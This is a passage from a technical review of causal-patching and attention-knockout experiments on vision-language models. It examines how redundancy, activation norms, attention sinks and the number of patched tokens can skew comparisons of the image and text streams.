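The decimals come from interpolating between layers. At layer 24 of Gemma 4, which is inside the band, denoising either stream would recover more than half of the answers, so both would look important, but noising either stream would leave more than half intact, so both would look dispensable. In LLaVA-1.5, direction matters this much over little more than one layer. For these questions, patching a few layers earlier or later can change the comparison more than switching direction.

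The band describes a set of questions, not all of which are redundant. If restoring the image tokens at some layer recovers 70 percent of the answers and restoring the text tokens recovers 60 percent, at least 30 percent must be recoverable from either stream. The others may depend on just one stream.

Counting correct answers can also make an additive model look redundant. In an invented example, clean image states favor the right answer by 6 and clean text states by 2, while degraded image states favor a wrong answer by 1 and degraded text states by 0.5. Clean image states with degraded text states then favor the right answer by 5.5, and degraded image states with clean text states favor it by 1, so either set of clean states seems to be enough on its own. This could happen in fewer cases if the degraded image were a different picture that strongly supported the wrong answer. Measuring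 logit differences would help to distinguish redundancy from addition.

The card-selection task from Dai and colleagues looks more like an AND, because restoring both streams at layer 24 worked far better than restoring either one alone. If the identity held exactly for this task, noising either stream would lower the score by about 0.51, which is more than the roughly 0.37 gained by denoising either one. This is only an estimate because the answers are several tokens long.

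### A gray image as a separate test

Noising the image with the same degraded pictures would add no information to these curves. Bhutani and colleagues therefore ran a separate test by pasting the image states of a plain gray picture into the clean run. The gray-image crossing is the first layer at which at least half of the answers that depended on the picture survived this replacement. They measured it on a coarser set of layers than the other crossings in the table.

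They used it to predict the image crossing of each model from the other six. The average error was 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 for a prediction that placed the crossing at the same relative depth in every model. On GQA, the errors were 1.53 and 3.08. When they defined the crossings at a quarter instead of a half, the errors on GQA were 4.01 and 3.86, so the advantage disappeared.

The gray-image test leaves the mixture [P, I gray, T clean], which differs from text restoration only in the picture that replaces the original. Its crossing should therefore be close to the text crossing, and the two are less than two layers apart in every model. The test is new evidence because it uses a different replacement picture and a different selection of questions, but like text restoration, it measures how early the text states can supply the answer. The gray-image crossing comes before the text crossing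 in five models. This would make sense if a gray picture supports a wrong answer less than a degraded photograph does, but the differences are small relative to the spacing between the tested layers.

### Blocking attention instead of replacing states

Some of the earlier studies also used attention knockout, which blocks attention between positions. It removes a route instead of replacing states, and the model redistributes the attention weight among the remaining positions. Like noising, a knockout starts from a clean run and tests whether the model still gives the same answer.

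Bhutani and colleagues blocked all text positions from attending to the image at a given layer and every later one. Half of the image-dependent answers survived when the cut began at layer 10.09 in LLaVA-1.5, 12.94 in Qwen2-VL and 22.25 in Gemma 4. They compared these cutoffs with the image crossings and found a gap of 4.14 layers in Gemma, though one of its three confidence intervals did not rule out a gap of zero. The text crossing may be a better comparison, because after the cut the text positions have only the image information they have already received. Gemma's cutoff is 0.21 layers from its text crossing, so most of the gap could be the redundancy band. LLaVA's cutoff is closer to its image crossing, and Gemma showed almost no gap on GQA.

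*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* blocks all attention from one group of tokens to another at every layer. The last three columns give the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the group that can no longer attend to the other named first.

| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Readout to image | Question words to image | Readout to question words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
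| Qwen3-VL-4B, recognition, shapes | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, relations, shapes | 100.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, relations, photographs | 85.1 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, localization, photographs | 55.7 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, relations, shapes | 100.0 | 0.0 | −37.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, recognition, shapes | 100.0 | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |

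The researchers inferred from the experiments with matched images that Qwen3-VL-4B normally reads a shape directly from the image, and that it handles relations between shapes through the text states. But blocking the direct route for shapes did not lower accuracy. Stopping the question words from attending to the image lowered accuracy on relations by only 10.5 points, which left it far above the 25 percent that the model scored without an image.

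The researchers conclude that the model reroutes, and that knockouts can show what a model could do rather than what it normally does. But as in the noise experiments, the model may always use both routes, and the unblocked template tokens may provide another route.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a model's preference for the right answer weakens. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in text-only models, backup heads compensate only partly when researchers disable another head. One study found that they replaced about 70 percent of the lost contribution to the logits. *Pathways* reports nearly complete compensation, but it measures accuracy, which would not change after a 30 percent loss of the head's contribution if the right answer still had the highest logit.

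*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) examines the layers after a similar block between the question and the image. It divides the information behind an answer into a vision-specific part, a language-specific part, and a joint part that requires both. On a task about choosing relations, the language-specific and joint parts rose sharply in layers 20 to 32. The paper describes this as partial compensation, which uses more total information than the normal route.

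Simple redundancy doesn't explain the LLaVA result. The patching results for recognition suggested the direct route there too, but stopping the question words from attending to the image lowered accuracy to 24.5 percent, the same as with no image. Processing the question may require information common to both pictures in a pair, such as the presence of a single object. Swapping text states between the pictures cannot reveal this dependence, because the swap leaves shared information unchanged.

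### Two directions with the picture held fixed

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* compares the two directions of patching at the readout position, using its pairs of questions, one about the color an object has in the picture and one about its usual color. Both questions have a correct answer, so neither run is corrupted in the usual sense. With a picture of a blue strawberry, patching the readout state from the run about the pictured color into the run about the usual color should change the answer from "red" to "blue", and the reverse patch should change it from "blue" to "red".

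The analysis includes only examples in which the model answered both questions as expected, between 73 and 212 per model. The table gives the first layer at which each patch flipped half of the answers.

| Model | Layers | Toward the color shown | Toward the usual color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 | 12 | 31 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 26 | 13 | 25 |
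| PaliGemma 2 10B | 42 | 31 | 40 |

The researchers infer that models report what they see by default and need extra processing to report what they know. The results also have an OR-like pattern. With patching at layer 20, LLaVA-NeXT usually answers with the color shown if either the readout state or the states at the other positions come from the run with the question about the picture. It generally answers with the usual color only if both come from the other run.

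Flip counts may exaggerate this difference. When the picture showed the wrong color, the models correctly answered only 17.7 to 55.7 percent of questions about the usual color, compared with at least 86 percent of questions about the picture. Even in the examples that passed the filter, the usual color may have had a narrow lead that a small change could reverse. But restoration scores based on logits also rose earlier toward the color shown, so narrow leads are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

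The researchers then identified a small group of attention heads with strong effects. Per-head patches flipped 26.9 to 74.0 percent of answers toward the color shown and 0.0 to 2.6 percent toward the usual color. The successful patches came from the question about the picture and removed answers from stored knowledge, so they are evidence that the heads are necessary for those answers. The reverse patches test whether the heads are sufficient to restore the answers, and they almost always failed. The paper nonetheless presents these figures as evidence of sufficiency.

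The researchers also tested necessity by setting the whole group's output to zero at the readout position. They did this for the original heads and for a second group, which they selected by changing the picture while keeping the question fixed. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Model | Heads from changed questions: usual color | Heads from changed questions: color shown | Heads from changed pictures: usual color | Heads from changed pictures: color shown |
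|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

The researchers compare the first and last columns and conclude that answers based on the picture are more robust. Every value in the last column is below every value in the first. But within the second group of heads, the asymmetry reverses in the two Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT. Which answer looks fragile therefore depends partly on which input the researchers changed when they selected the heads.

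Every patch was at the readout position, so an effect "toward the color shown" does not come from patching image tokens. In a causal model with the image first, patching image tokens would do nothing here, since only the question changes. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) patches both image and text tokens, under changes to the picture and changes to the question. When two objects swap places in the picture, patching image tokens recovers the most, but when the question reverses the objects' roles, patching the words that name them recovers the most.

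## Measurements of activation size in image and text tokens

Each patch replaces one vector with another, and the vectors at image and text positions can differ greatly in length. A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It affects how much later layers can change a token's state, how similar the token's early and late states are, and the result of averaging vectors.

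Researchers have measured two kinds of large activations that are easy to confuse. Image tokens as a group often have much larger activation norms than text tokens, with the difference spread over all dimensions. A few tokens of either kind also have a massive activation, an extremely large value in one or two fixed dimensions.

### Long image vectors

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compared the norms of image and text tokens in nine models. They built these by joining each of three language models (OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B) to each of three image encoders, training only the network that connects them. In all nine models, image tokens had larger norms than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The largest norms were around 1,000 in the OLMo models and above 100,000 in some of the others.

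They then plotted the entries of the image token with the largest norm in each model. The entries roughly followed a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 in the OLMo models and 1,700 to 11,000 in the others. A vector of 4,096 entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a norm of about 64σ, so moderate entries alone can explain these norms. Because the test covers only one token per model, it could miss a token with a single extreme entry. In the LLaMA3 models, such a token could still have a smaller norm than an ordinary image token.

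Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the average norms of vectors entering the language model in several released models.

| Model | Image | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Ovis 2.5 | 64.00 | 1.38 | 46 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Some text tokens also have unusually large norms. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the markers that open and close the image have norms of 2.46 and 2.33, while the average text vector has a norm of 0.68. A study that counts every token after the image as text would include the closing marker.

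A difference in norm between image and text tokens at the input may not persist through later layers. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, measured the median norm after every layer of Vicuna-7B, a language model whose weights they mostly kept frozen. When they trained a connector for a single dataset, image tokens had a larger median norm than text tokens in every layer. In a variant of LLaVA-1.5 trained on many tasks, this was true only in the early layers. A study that patches layer 20 therefore needs the norms at that layer.

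### Large values in a few dimensions

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that certain image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B drew strong attention from every word of the text, including words unrelated to that part of the picture. These tokens had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The start token has massive activations in the same two dimensions, both in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in LLaMA-2, the language model it descends from. Tokens that draw much attention but carry little content are called attention sinks.

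To identify sinks, Kang and colleagues divided the value in each of these dimensions by the root mean square (RMS) of all the token's entries:

*s*(x) = largest value of |x(*d*)| / RMS(x) over the sink dimensions *d*

They counted a token as a sink if *s* was at least 20. In a vector with 4,096 entries, this means one dimension supplies about 10 percent of the squared length, while an average dimension supplies 0.02 percent. A token can be very long without being a sink. The long tokens that Krojer and colleagues plotted would have a far lower *s*, because the largest of several thousand draws from a bell curve is only about four standard deviations from the mean.

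Kang and colleagues also blocked text tokens from attending to the image sinks. Performance hardly changed, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. On one dataset, 90.5 percent of the sinks were in the background of the picture, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens.

Some image sinks may originate in the image encoder. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SinkPruner* that most encoder outputs had norms below 60, while about 1 percent had norms between roughly 60 and 250. These outliers tended to come from uniform areas such as sky or walls. Their method for discarding image tokens merges the outliers into one token, and it reduced the proportion of sinks in the language model by about 73 percent. The method also discards many other tokens, so the outliers may not account for the whole reduction.

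In their single-task models, Shukor and Cord found tokens with extremely large norms among both the text and image tokens. In the multitask setup, such tokens appeared mainly in the system message, and the image tokens did not seem to include any. The multitask result appears to conflict with the image-token sinks that Kang and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the variant that Shukor and Cord mainly analyzed pools the patches through a small transformer, which may leave no separate background patches to become sinks. They also measured the norm of the whole activation rather than its size in the sink dimensions.

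| Models | Image tokens longer than text? | Massive activations at image tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models built by Krojer and colleagues | Yes, often 10 to 100 times | Not in the longest token of each model |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes, at the input | Yes, in dimensions 1415 and 2533 (7B) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Not compared in these studies | Yes, in dimensions 458 and 2570 |
| InternVL2-8B | Not compared in these studies | Yes, in dimension 3584 |
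| Single-task models on frozen Vicuna | Yes, in every layer | Extremely long tokens, dimensions not given |
| Multitask variant of LLaVA-1.5 | Yes, in early layers | None apparent |

### Why long vectors turn slowly

Most current language models use pre-normalization, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP block reads it:

new state = h + F(Norm(h))

Here h is the old state and F is the block. The length of h hardly affects what the block reads, so it should have little effect on the size of the update. It does affect how far the update turns h. If the update has length C and forms an angle α with h, *The Unseen Bias* gives the angle θ through which the state turns as

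tan θ = C · sin α / (‖h‖ + C · cos α)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. At a right angle, this reduces to C / ‖h‖. An update of length 10 then turns a vector of length 100 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees. The table extends this to ten such updates, all at right angles to the starting vector and to one another. The cosines compare the final state with the starting one.

| Starting length | Turn after one update | Cosine | Turn after ten updates | Cosine |
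|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6° | 0.995 | 18° | 0.95 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.71 | 72° | 0.30 |

Krojer and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared tokens at different layers of their nine models with the same tokens at the input. Cosine similarity often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers for image tokens but often fell below 0.4 by layer 4 for text tokens.

An early image state may therefore resemble a late one because the vector was long to begin with. Replacing the late state with the early one then changes little, and this small effect is weak evidence of how much the answer depends on that position. It also does not show that image tokens enter the decoder rich in meaning, as Shanbhag and colleagues argued from their early-to-late patches, since meaningless vectors of the same length would also change direction slowly.

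The best evidence that length causes the slow turning comes from a training experiment in *The Unseen Bias*. Li, Xue and colleagues trained LLaVA-style models with and without an extra normalization layer that initially gave image vectors the average length of text vectors. With the layer, image and text vectors stayed close in length throughout the network and turned at much more similar rates. The models also differed in other ways. For example, the Llama-3.2-3B version scored 53.21 on MMLU, a text-only test, with the layer and 45.19 without it. Running the same early-to-late patches on models with and without the layer would still be a good test of how much of the stream asymmetry comes from length.

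Ovis 2.5 does not fit the theory well. Its image vectors are 46 times as long as its text vectors by the measure above, yet both kinds of token turn at nearly the same rate. The formula assumes that all tokens in a layer receive updates of the same length and angle, which may be false in Ovis. The norm of 64 may also be misleading because it describes entries in a table of visual vectors. If the model mixes several entries to represent a patch, the mixture can be shorter than any of them.

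Qwen2-VL-7B is another exception. Krojer and colleagues found that the similarity of its image tokens to their input states fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers. Its language model was trained together with the other parts, unlike those in their own nine combinations. Yet when Shanbhag and colleagues pasted early image states into the last layers of three models, the effect was weakest in the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. If the two sizes behave alike, similarity between early and late states cannot explain this weak effect. The small number of layers left after the paste is a better explanation.

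### What a patch does to an attention sink

Suppose that a start token has a value of 2,000 in one dimension and that its other entries together have length 50. After normalization, the other entries have only a fortieth of the size of the large one. The token's key, the vector that determines how much attention it attracts, is then almost the same for every prompt. An early-to-late patch can remove this sink in four steps:

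1. An early MLP writes the massive activation, and the residual stream carries it through the later layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found that it appears in layer 2.
2. The researcher saves the start token's state from before that layer and pastes it into a late layer, so the activation is missing there.
3. The next attention layer computes an ordinary key from the pasted state. The attention weights of each position must add up to one, so the weight that the start token loses moves to other tokens.
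4. Every position that attended to the start token now receives a different mixture of information, even if the researcher did not patch that position.

In an invented example, a head gives the start token an attention score of 6 and each of 600 other tokens a score of 0. The start token then receives 40 percent of the attention. If a patch lowers its score to 0, the weight on the other tokens rises from 60 to almost 100 percent, so their contribution grows by two-thirds. The output may change a lot even though the patch has removed no information about the picture or the question.

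No patching experiment here isolates this effect, but Kang and colleagues report a related failure. Their method moves 60 percent of the attention on sinks, including sinks in the text, to other image tokens. Performance improved when they applied it to selected heads, but the model scored zero on all three benchmarks in this test when they applied it to all heads. The weakened sinks or the extra attention to the image could have caused the failure. A patch that removes the start token's sink would similarly shift attention to other tokens.

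Whether this can distort a comparison depends on which group contains the start token. In LLaVA, the start token comes before the image, and Bhutani and colleagues' grouping puts it in neither group. In Shanbhag and colleagues' PaliGemma experiment, it may have been in either group. If it was in the text group, its missing sink could have contributed to the large text effect, but only if the patches overwrote layer inputs. If it was in the image group, the missing sink could have increased the small image effect.

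Experiments that copy states between matched images at the same layer avoid most of this problem. A start token placed before the image has the same state in both runs. Sinks within the image can move when the background changes, but patching all image positions copies the donor's sinks too. Patching only part of the image could delete a sink or add a second one.

### The jump at layer 7

A massive activation might also explain the sudden update to text tokens that Shanbhag and colleagues found at layer 7 of PaliGemma-3B. They interpret the update as a stage at which the model mainly processes text. The massive-activation explanation is an inference that their paper does not test.

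The reported update size is an average over all tokens of each kind. Suppose a layer normally changes every token by 50, but changes one token by 3,000 because it writes a massive activation there. If that token is one of 12 text tokens, the text average rises to about 296. If it is one of 1,024 image tokens, the image average rises only to about 53. A single unusual text token could therefore produce a jump that looks specific to text, even if one image token changed just as much.

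The short duration of the jump fits this explanation, since a layer needs to write the activation only once and the residual stream then carries it forward. But layer 7 of 18 is late compared with layer 2 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and Kang and colleagues did not examine PaliGemma. Plotting the update separately for each position and dimension would show whether a sink forms at layer 7. If one does, all the states that Shanbhag and colleagues took from layers 2–4 would lack it.

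### Averages and distance measures

Massive activations can also distort averages. Suppose an MLP writes a value of 2,000 at the start token and almost nothing in that dimension at 19 other text tokens. The average over all 20 tokens is about 100. Replacing each output with the average would reduce the start token's value to a twentieth and raise every other text token's value from almost nothing to about 100. If one of 576 image tokens had a value of 2,000 and the rest were near zero, the average would be about 3.5.

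Chowdhury and colleagues left the residual stream in place in their averaging experiment, so an activation written before the patched layers would survive. A forward sweep would disrupt the sink as soon as it reached the layer where the sink forms, while a backward sweep would reach that layer only near the end. If their text group included the start token, a sudden fall in accuracy at that layer could be due to losing the sink rather than to a need to process the question.

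Averaging also shortens vectors that point in different directions. For *n* vectors of equal length *r* with an average pairwise cosine of *c*, the length of their average is

*r* · √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) · *c*)

To use invented numbers, if 576 image vectors of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of 0.8, their mean is 89 percent as long as each original vector, while the mean of 20 text vectors with an average cosine of 0.2 is 49 percent as long. Shukor and Cord found that the actual similarity among image tokens or among text tokens depends on the model and on how the tokens are summarized. If a researcher patches these means into the residual stream, later updates will change the direction of the text mean more easily because it has been shortened more.

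Distance measures have similar problems. In the earlier example, an update of 10 moves both vectors by the same Euclidean distance, but the cosine similarity between the old and new states is 0.995 for the long vector and 0.71 for the short one. Shanbhag and colleagues measured the stability of image tokens with cosine similarity and the size of updates with Euclidean distance. Their plots can therefore show very stable image tokens alongside updates of similar size in both streams.

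A massive activation can also keep cosine similarity high when the other entries change a lot. If the start token keeps its value of 2,000 while all its other entries change sign, the cosine between the old and new states is still 0.999.

### Long tokens and the tokens that repair answers

If the length of image tokens' activation vectors explained the effects of patching them, restoring the tokens with the longest vectors should repair the most answers. To test this, Bhutani and colleagues ranked image tokens by their estimated influence on the clean answer and compared the top 16 with the 16 that had the longest vectors. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The median was 0.032 to 0.103 across models, or about one to three shared tokens. This overlap was small but somewhat higher than the 0.014 to 0.048 they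 expected by chance.

Part of this result follows from the ranking method, which multiplies the difference between a token's clean and degraded states by an estimate of how much that difference matters. A massive activation that is the same in both runs adds nothing to the score. But the researchers also restored tokens in order of activation length and counted how many it took to recover half of the answers that a full patch recovers. In LLaVA-1.5, it took about 252 tokens in this order and 127 in random order. In Gemma 4, it took 82 in order of length and 53 in random order. The two orders gave similar results in the other three models.

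Image tokens with large activation norms were therefore not especially useful for repairing answers. This comparison covers only image tokens, so the overall difference in norm between image and text tokens could still affect comparisons between the two.

### Controls for vector length

A simple precaution is to report norms for each stream at every source and target layer. A median can hide a few sinks, and a few extreme tokens can dominate a mean. Even the maximum can miss a sink if ordinary image tokens have larger norms. The score *s* solves that problem but requires knowing the model's sink dimensions. Its threshold of 20 is also stricter in narrower models. In a vector with 2,048 entries, the width of PaliGemma-3B's decoder, one dimension must supply about 20 percent of the squared length instead of 10 percent.

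Researchers can also leave start tokens, image markers and sinks out of the patch, which keeps an early-to-late patch from removing a sink. However, the excluded positions keep the recipient's information, so the patch omits the donor's information there. This probably matters little for image sinks, since blocking them had little effect in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but a marker after the image may have collected useful information. Excluding four special tokens removes a fifth of a 20-token text group but less than 1 percent of a 576-token image group. The excluded positions need to be the same in both runs, since a token may be a sink in only one of them.

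A third control rescales each donor state to the recipient's length:

rescaled state = donor state · (recipient length / donor length)

Rescaling the pasted state to the length of the state it replaces lets later updates change its direction about as easily as they would have changed the original's. It does not change the next block's normalized input, because normalization removes differences in length. For the same reason, rescaling has no effect on a state that goes straight to the output head, so it could not reduce the text effect in an early-to-late patch that overwrites the final output at the readout position.

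Rescaling can also distort the results. Stretching a short early state makes it harder for the remaining layers to correct, which could increase the measured effect. If only the donor has a massive activation, shrinking it to the recipient's length almost erases the donor's ordinary content. If only the recipient has one, rescaling spreads the recipient's extra length over all of the donor's dimensions without restoring the sink.

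Finally, researchers can patch in a random vector with the same norm as the donor state as a control. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any particular state is typically around 0.02 in size, so it will probably be unlike anything the model normally processes. It also lacks any massive activation. It may do more damage than a real but irrelevant state and make the donor look harmless by comparison. A state from another token in the same stream, rescaled to the donor's norm, is a more natural control, but it may contain relevant information. Researchers could use both controls. They can also make a separate correction by dividing the patch's effect by the size of the change.

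The random vector would be especially useful when early image states are patched into late layers, since these patches may have small effects for two reasons. If the early states work because they resemble the late ones, random vectors should do much more damage at the same positions and layers. If random vectors also do little damage, the output hardly depends on those positions so late in the network, and the experiment cannot show whether the early states were good replacements.

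## Experiments that vary how many tokens are patched

Patching the image stream usually overwrites many more token positions than patching the text stream, so comparing the two streams also compares patching many positions with patching few. Rescaling the pasted vectors does not remove this difference in number.

### How uneven the groups are

With a 12-token question, LLaVA-1.5 has about 48 times as many image tokens as text tokens (576 image tokens), InternVL3.5 has about 21 times as many (256 for a picture that fits in one tile), Qwen3.5 about 6 times (a median of 70), and PaliGemma at 448 pixels about 85 times (1,024). The number of image tokens also depends on how large the researcher draws the picture. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) rendered the same bar charts at two sizes, which gave Qwen2.5-VL 2,304 image tokens and InternVL3.5 256.

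In an invented example, each of 576 image tokens adds 0.01 to the logit difference between two answers. One word of a 12-word question adds 3, and the other 11 add nothing.

| Patch | Effect, image | Effect, text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 5.76 | 3 |
| Average single token | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Best single token | 0.01 | 3 |
| 12 random tokens of the stream | 0.12 | 3 |

The image ranks above the text only when the researcher patches all of each modality's tokens at once, because this combines hundreds of small contributions from the image tokens. Patching one token at a time favors the text, whose content is concentrated in one place. The number of tokens patched can therefore bias the comparison toward either modality.

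The number of patched tokens cannot explain the large text effects in the whole-stream experiments of Shanbhag and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues, because in both the text tokens had the larger effect despite being fewer. It is a more serious concern for the color swaps of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, where patching a dozen image tokens might have flipped far fewer answers than patching all of them.

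### Ten copies of one fact

The example above assumes that contributions add up. Suppose instead that ten image tokens all encode that a car is red, and that the model answers "red" if at least one of them is intact. Removing any one token has no effect, but removing all ten removes the answer. Restoring any one token in a corrupted picture brings back "red", so the ten single-token effects add up to ten times the total effect. If the model needs at least five of the ten tokens, patching a single token has no effect, whether the patch removes or restores it.

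InternVL3.5 shows this pattern on a larger scale. It receives most pictures twice, as a small thumbnail and as a set of detailed tiles. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked the model to list the objects in a picture and replaced the tokens covering one object with an average image vector. Accuracy fell by 9.5 points when they replaced the tokens in the thumbnail, 6.6 points in the tiles, and 50.1 points in both, far more than the 16.1-point sum of the separate losses. Two copies of the same information would produce this result, with a small loss from removing either one and a large loss from removing both, although the paper describes the two views as synergistic rather than redundant.

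The measured effect of a token also depends on which other tokens the researcher counts as its surroundings. In one picture from *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025), a single patch raised the model's score for "Soup" by 3.48 within its three-by-three neighborhood. Replacing all nine patches at once had an effect of only 0.30 on the whole image, probably because other parts of the picture also indicated soup.

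### Restoring tokens in ranked order

Bhutani and colleagues measured how many clean image tokens it takes to repair an answer that a degraded picture has made wrong. They ranked the image tokens by

*r*(*i*) = (clean state at *i* − degraded state at *i*) · *g*(*i*)

Here *g*(*i*) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the degraded state would most increase the log probability of the clean answer. The product estimates how much restoring token *i* would help, assuming that the effect is proportional to the change. The researchers then restored the top 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 256 tokens, and then the full set. They defined *k*50 as the number of tokens needed to recover half as many answers as the full set does, interpolating between the tested values.

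| Model | Image tokens entering the language model | *k*50 in the encoder, ranked | *k*50 in the encoder, random | *k*50 after the connector, ranked | *k*50 after the connector, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 14.6 | 126.5 | 11.2 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 132 | 12.2 | 150.6 | 3.6 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 256 | 13.4 | 199.9 | 3.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70 | 22.6 | 89.4 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
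| Gemma 4 | 280 | – | – | 22.2 | 53.1 |

The connector converts the image encoder's output into vectors for the language model. Gemma 4 has no image encoder, so its values come from the first language-model layer where restoration worked.

The random values are medians over ten orders. Bhutani and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by the length of the clean state, the size of the difference between the clean and degraded states, or the size of the gradient alone. After the connector, the full ranking needed the fewest tokens in all five models, and the next-best order needed 1.7 to 2.7 times as many. In the encoder, ranking by the gradient alone needed slightly fewer tokens than the full ranking in Qwen2-VL (11.1) and clearly fewer in Qwen3.5 (14.8).

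The ranking uses the same answer that the patch is supposed to restore, which could make the small token counts look circular. As a check, the researchers also ranked tokens by how strongly they pushed the model away from its wrong answer. This ranking required 13 to 26 encoder tokens, compared with 11 to 23 for the original ranking in the same analysis.

In the three models that merge each two-by-two block of patches into one token, *k*50 falls after the merge to between a quarter and a third of its encoder value, so the tokens that restore the answer probably cover about the same area of the image before and after. Four tokens in one model may therefore hold the same amount of visual content as 15 in another.

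When tokens are restored in random order, recovering half of the effect requires restoring between 11 and 24 percent of the tokens after the connector. A random 22 percent of LLaVA's tokens would include only two or three of the 11 top-ranked ones on average, so many different subsets must be able to repair an answer. This may be partly because the unrestored tokens were blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded rather than blank, and still contained rough information about the picture. *k*50 would probably be higher if a gray image were used instead.

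In 25 of the 320 curves, restoring more tokens at some point recovered fewer answers. Bhutani and colleagues also did not rank or gradually restore text tokens, so *k*50 describes how image information is distributed but does not compare the image and text streams.

### Restoring a few tokens and removing them

A low *k*50 does not mean that removing those few tokens would destroy the answer. Suppose that the ten "red" tokens are scattered among 576 and that any one of them is enough to produce the answer. Patching in *k* random tokens restores the answer if they include at least one of the ten, which has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *k*/576)^10 and reaches one half at *k* = 39. Removing *k* random tokens destroys the answer only if they include all ten, which has a probability of about (*k*/576)^10 and reaches one half at *k* = 537.

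| Tokens needed to change the answer | Best tokens first | Random order, half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring clean tokens in a corrupted run | 1 | about 39 |
| Corrupting tokens in a clean run | 10 | about 537 |

The two random numbers add up to 576 because restoring 39 tokens leaves the other 537 corrupted. The same reasoning applies to Bhutani and colleagues' results at the connector, where the text vectors are still the same in both runs. Restoring a random 127 of LLaVA's tokens gives the same input as degrading the other 449 in the clean run. Half of the repairable answers would therefore survive damage to 78 percent of the image tokens.

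Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed information instead of restoring it. They replaced several sets of image tokens in the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 with the average image vector and tested whether the model could still name an object and draw a box around it.

| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Naming accuracy | Box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1 | 35.3 |
| Tokens covering the object | 8% | 19.4 | 5.9 |
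| Tokens with the largest gradient scores | 8% | 44.0 | 15.8 |
| Random | 8% | 56.6 | 35.1 |
| Random | 48% | 54.8 | 25.7 |

Replacing nearly half of the image tokens at random lowered naming accuracy by 3.3 points, while replacing the 8 percent that covered the object lowered it by 38.7 points. Replacing the tokens with the largest gradient scores lowered accuracy much less than replacing the object tokens, even though gradients helped Bhutani and colleagues find tokens that repair answers. The two studies used different gradient methods and tasks, but redundancy among the object tokens would explain the different results. A few well-chosen tokens can restore an object's name, but removing the same few leaves the rest of the object visible.

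### Equal numbers, different tokens

Researchers have used size-matched controls for image tokens since at least 2024, when *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* found that replacing object tokens hurt performance more than replacing similar numbers of random or high-gradient tokens. *CircuitProbe* (2025) found that replacing 573 object tokens in a video model lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by 92.6 percent, while replacing 900 random tokens lowered it by 10.7 percent.

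Which tokens matter depends on the question. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the tokens of one object in photographs of two objects, about 4 percent of the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, bounding-box accuracy for that object fell from 84.5 to 19.6 percent, but accuracy on the objects' relative position fell only from 96.1 to 94.8 percent. Replacing the same number of random tokens left the two scores at 84.4 and 95.4 percent, averaged over three draws. The choice of tokens hardly mattered for the position question until the researchers also removed a margin around the object. Position accuracy was similarly stable in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but that model answered only 24.8 percent of the position questions correctly before any tokens were replaced. That is about chance with four options, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

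Niu and colleagues controlled for the number of patched tokens in a restoration experiment. They changed the height of one bar in a chart by one axis tick, then patched image tokens from the original chart into the run on the altered chart, just before the first language-model layer. In Qwen2.5-VL, patching about 22 tokens around the changed top of the bar gave a mean restoration score of 0.783, while patching about 53 tokens in the unchanged body gave 0.328. The gap hardly changed when they used only charts in which the top covered no more tokens than the body.

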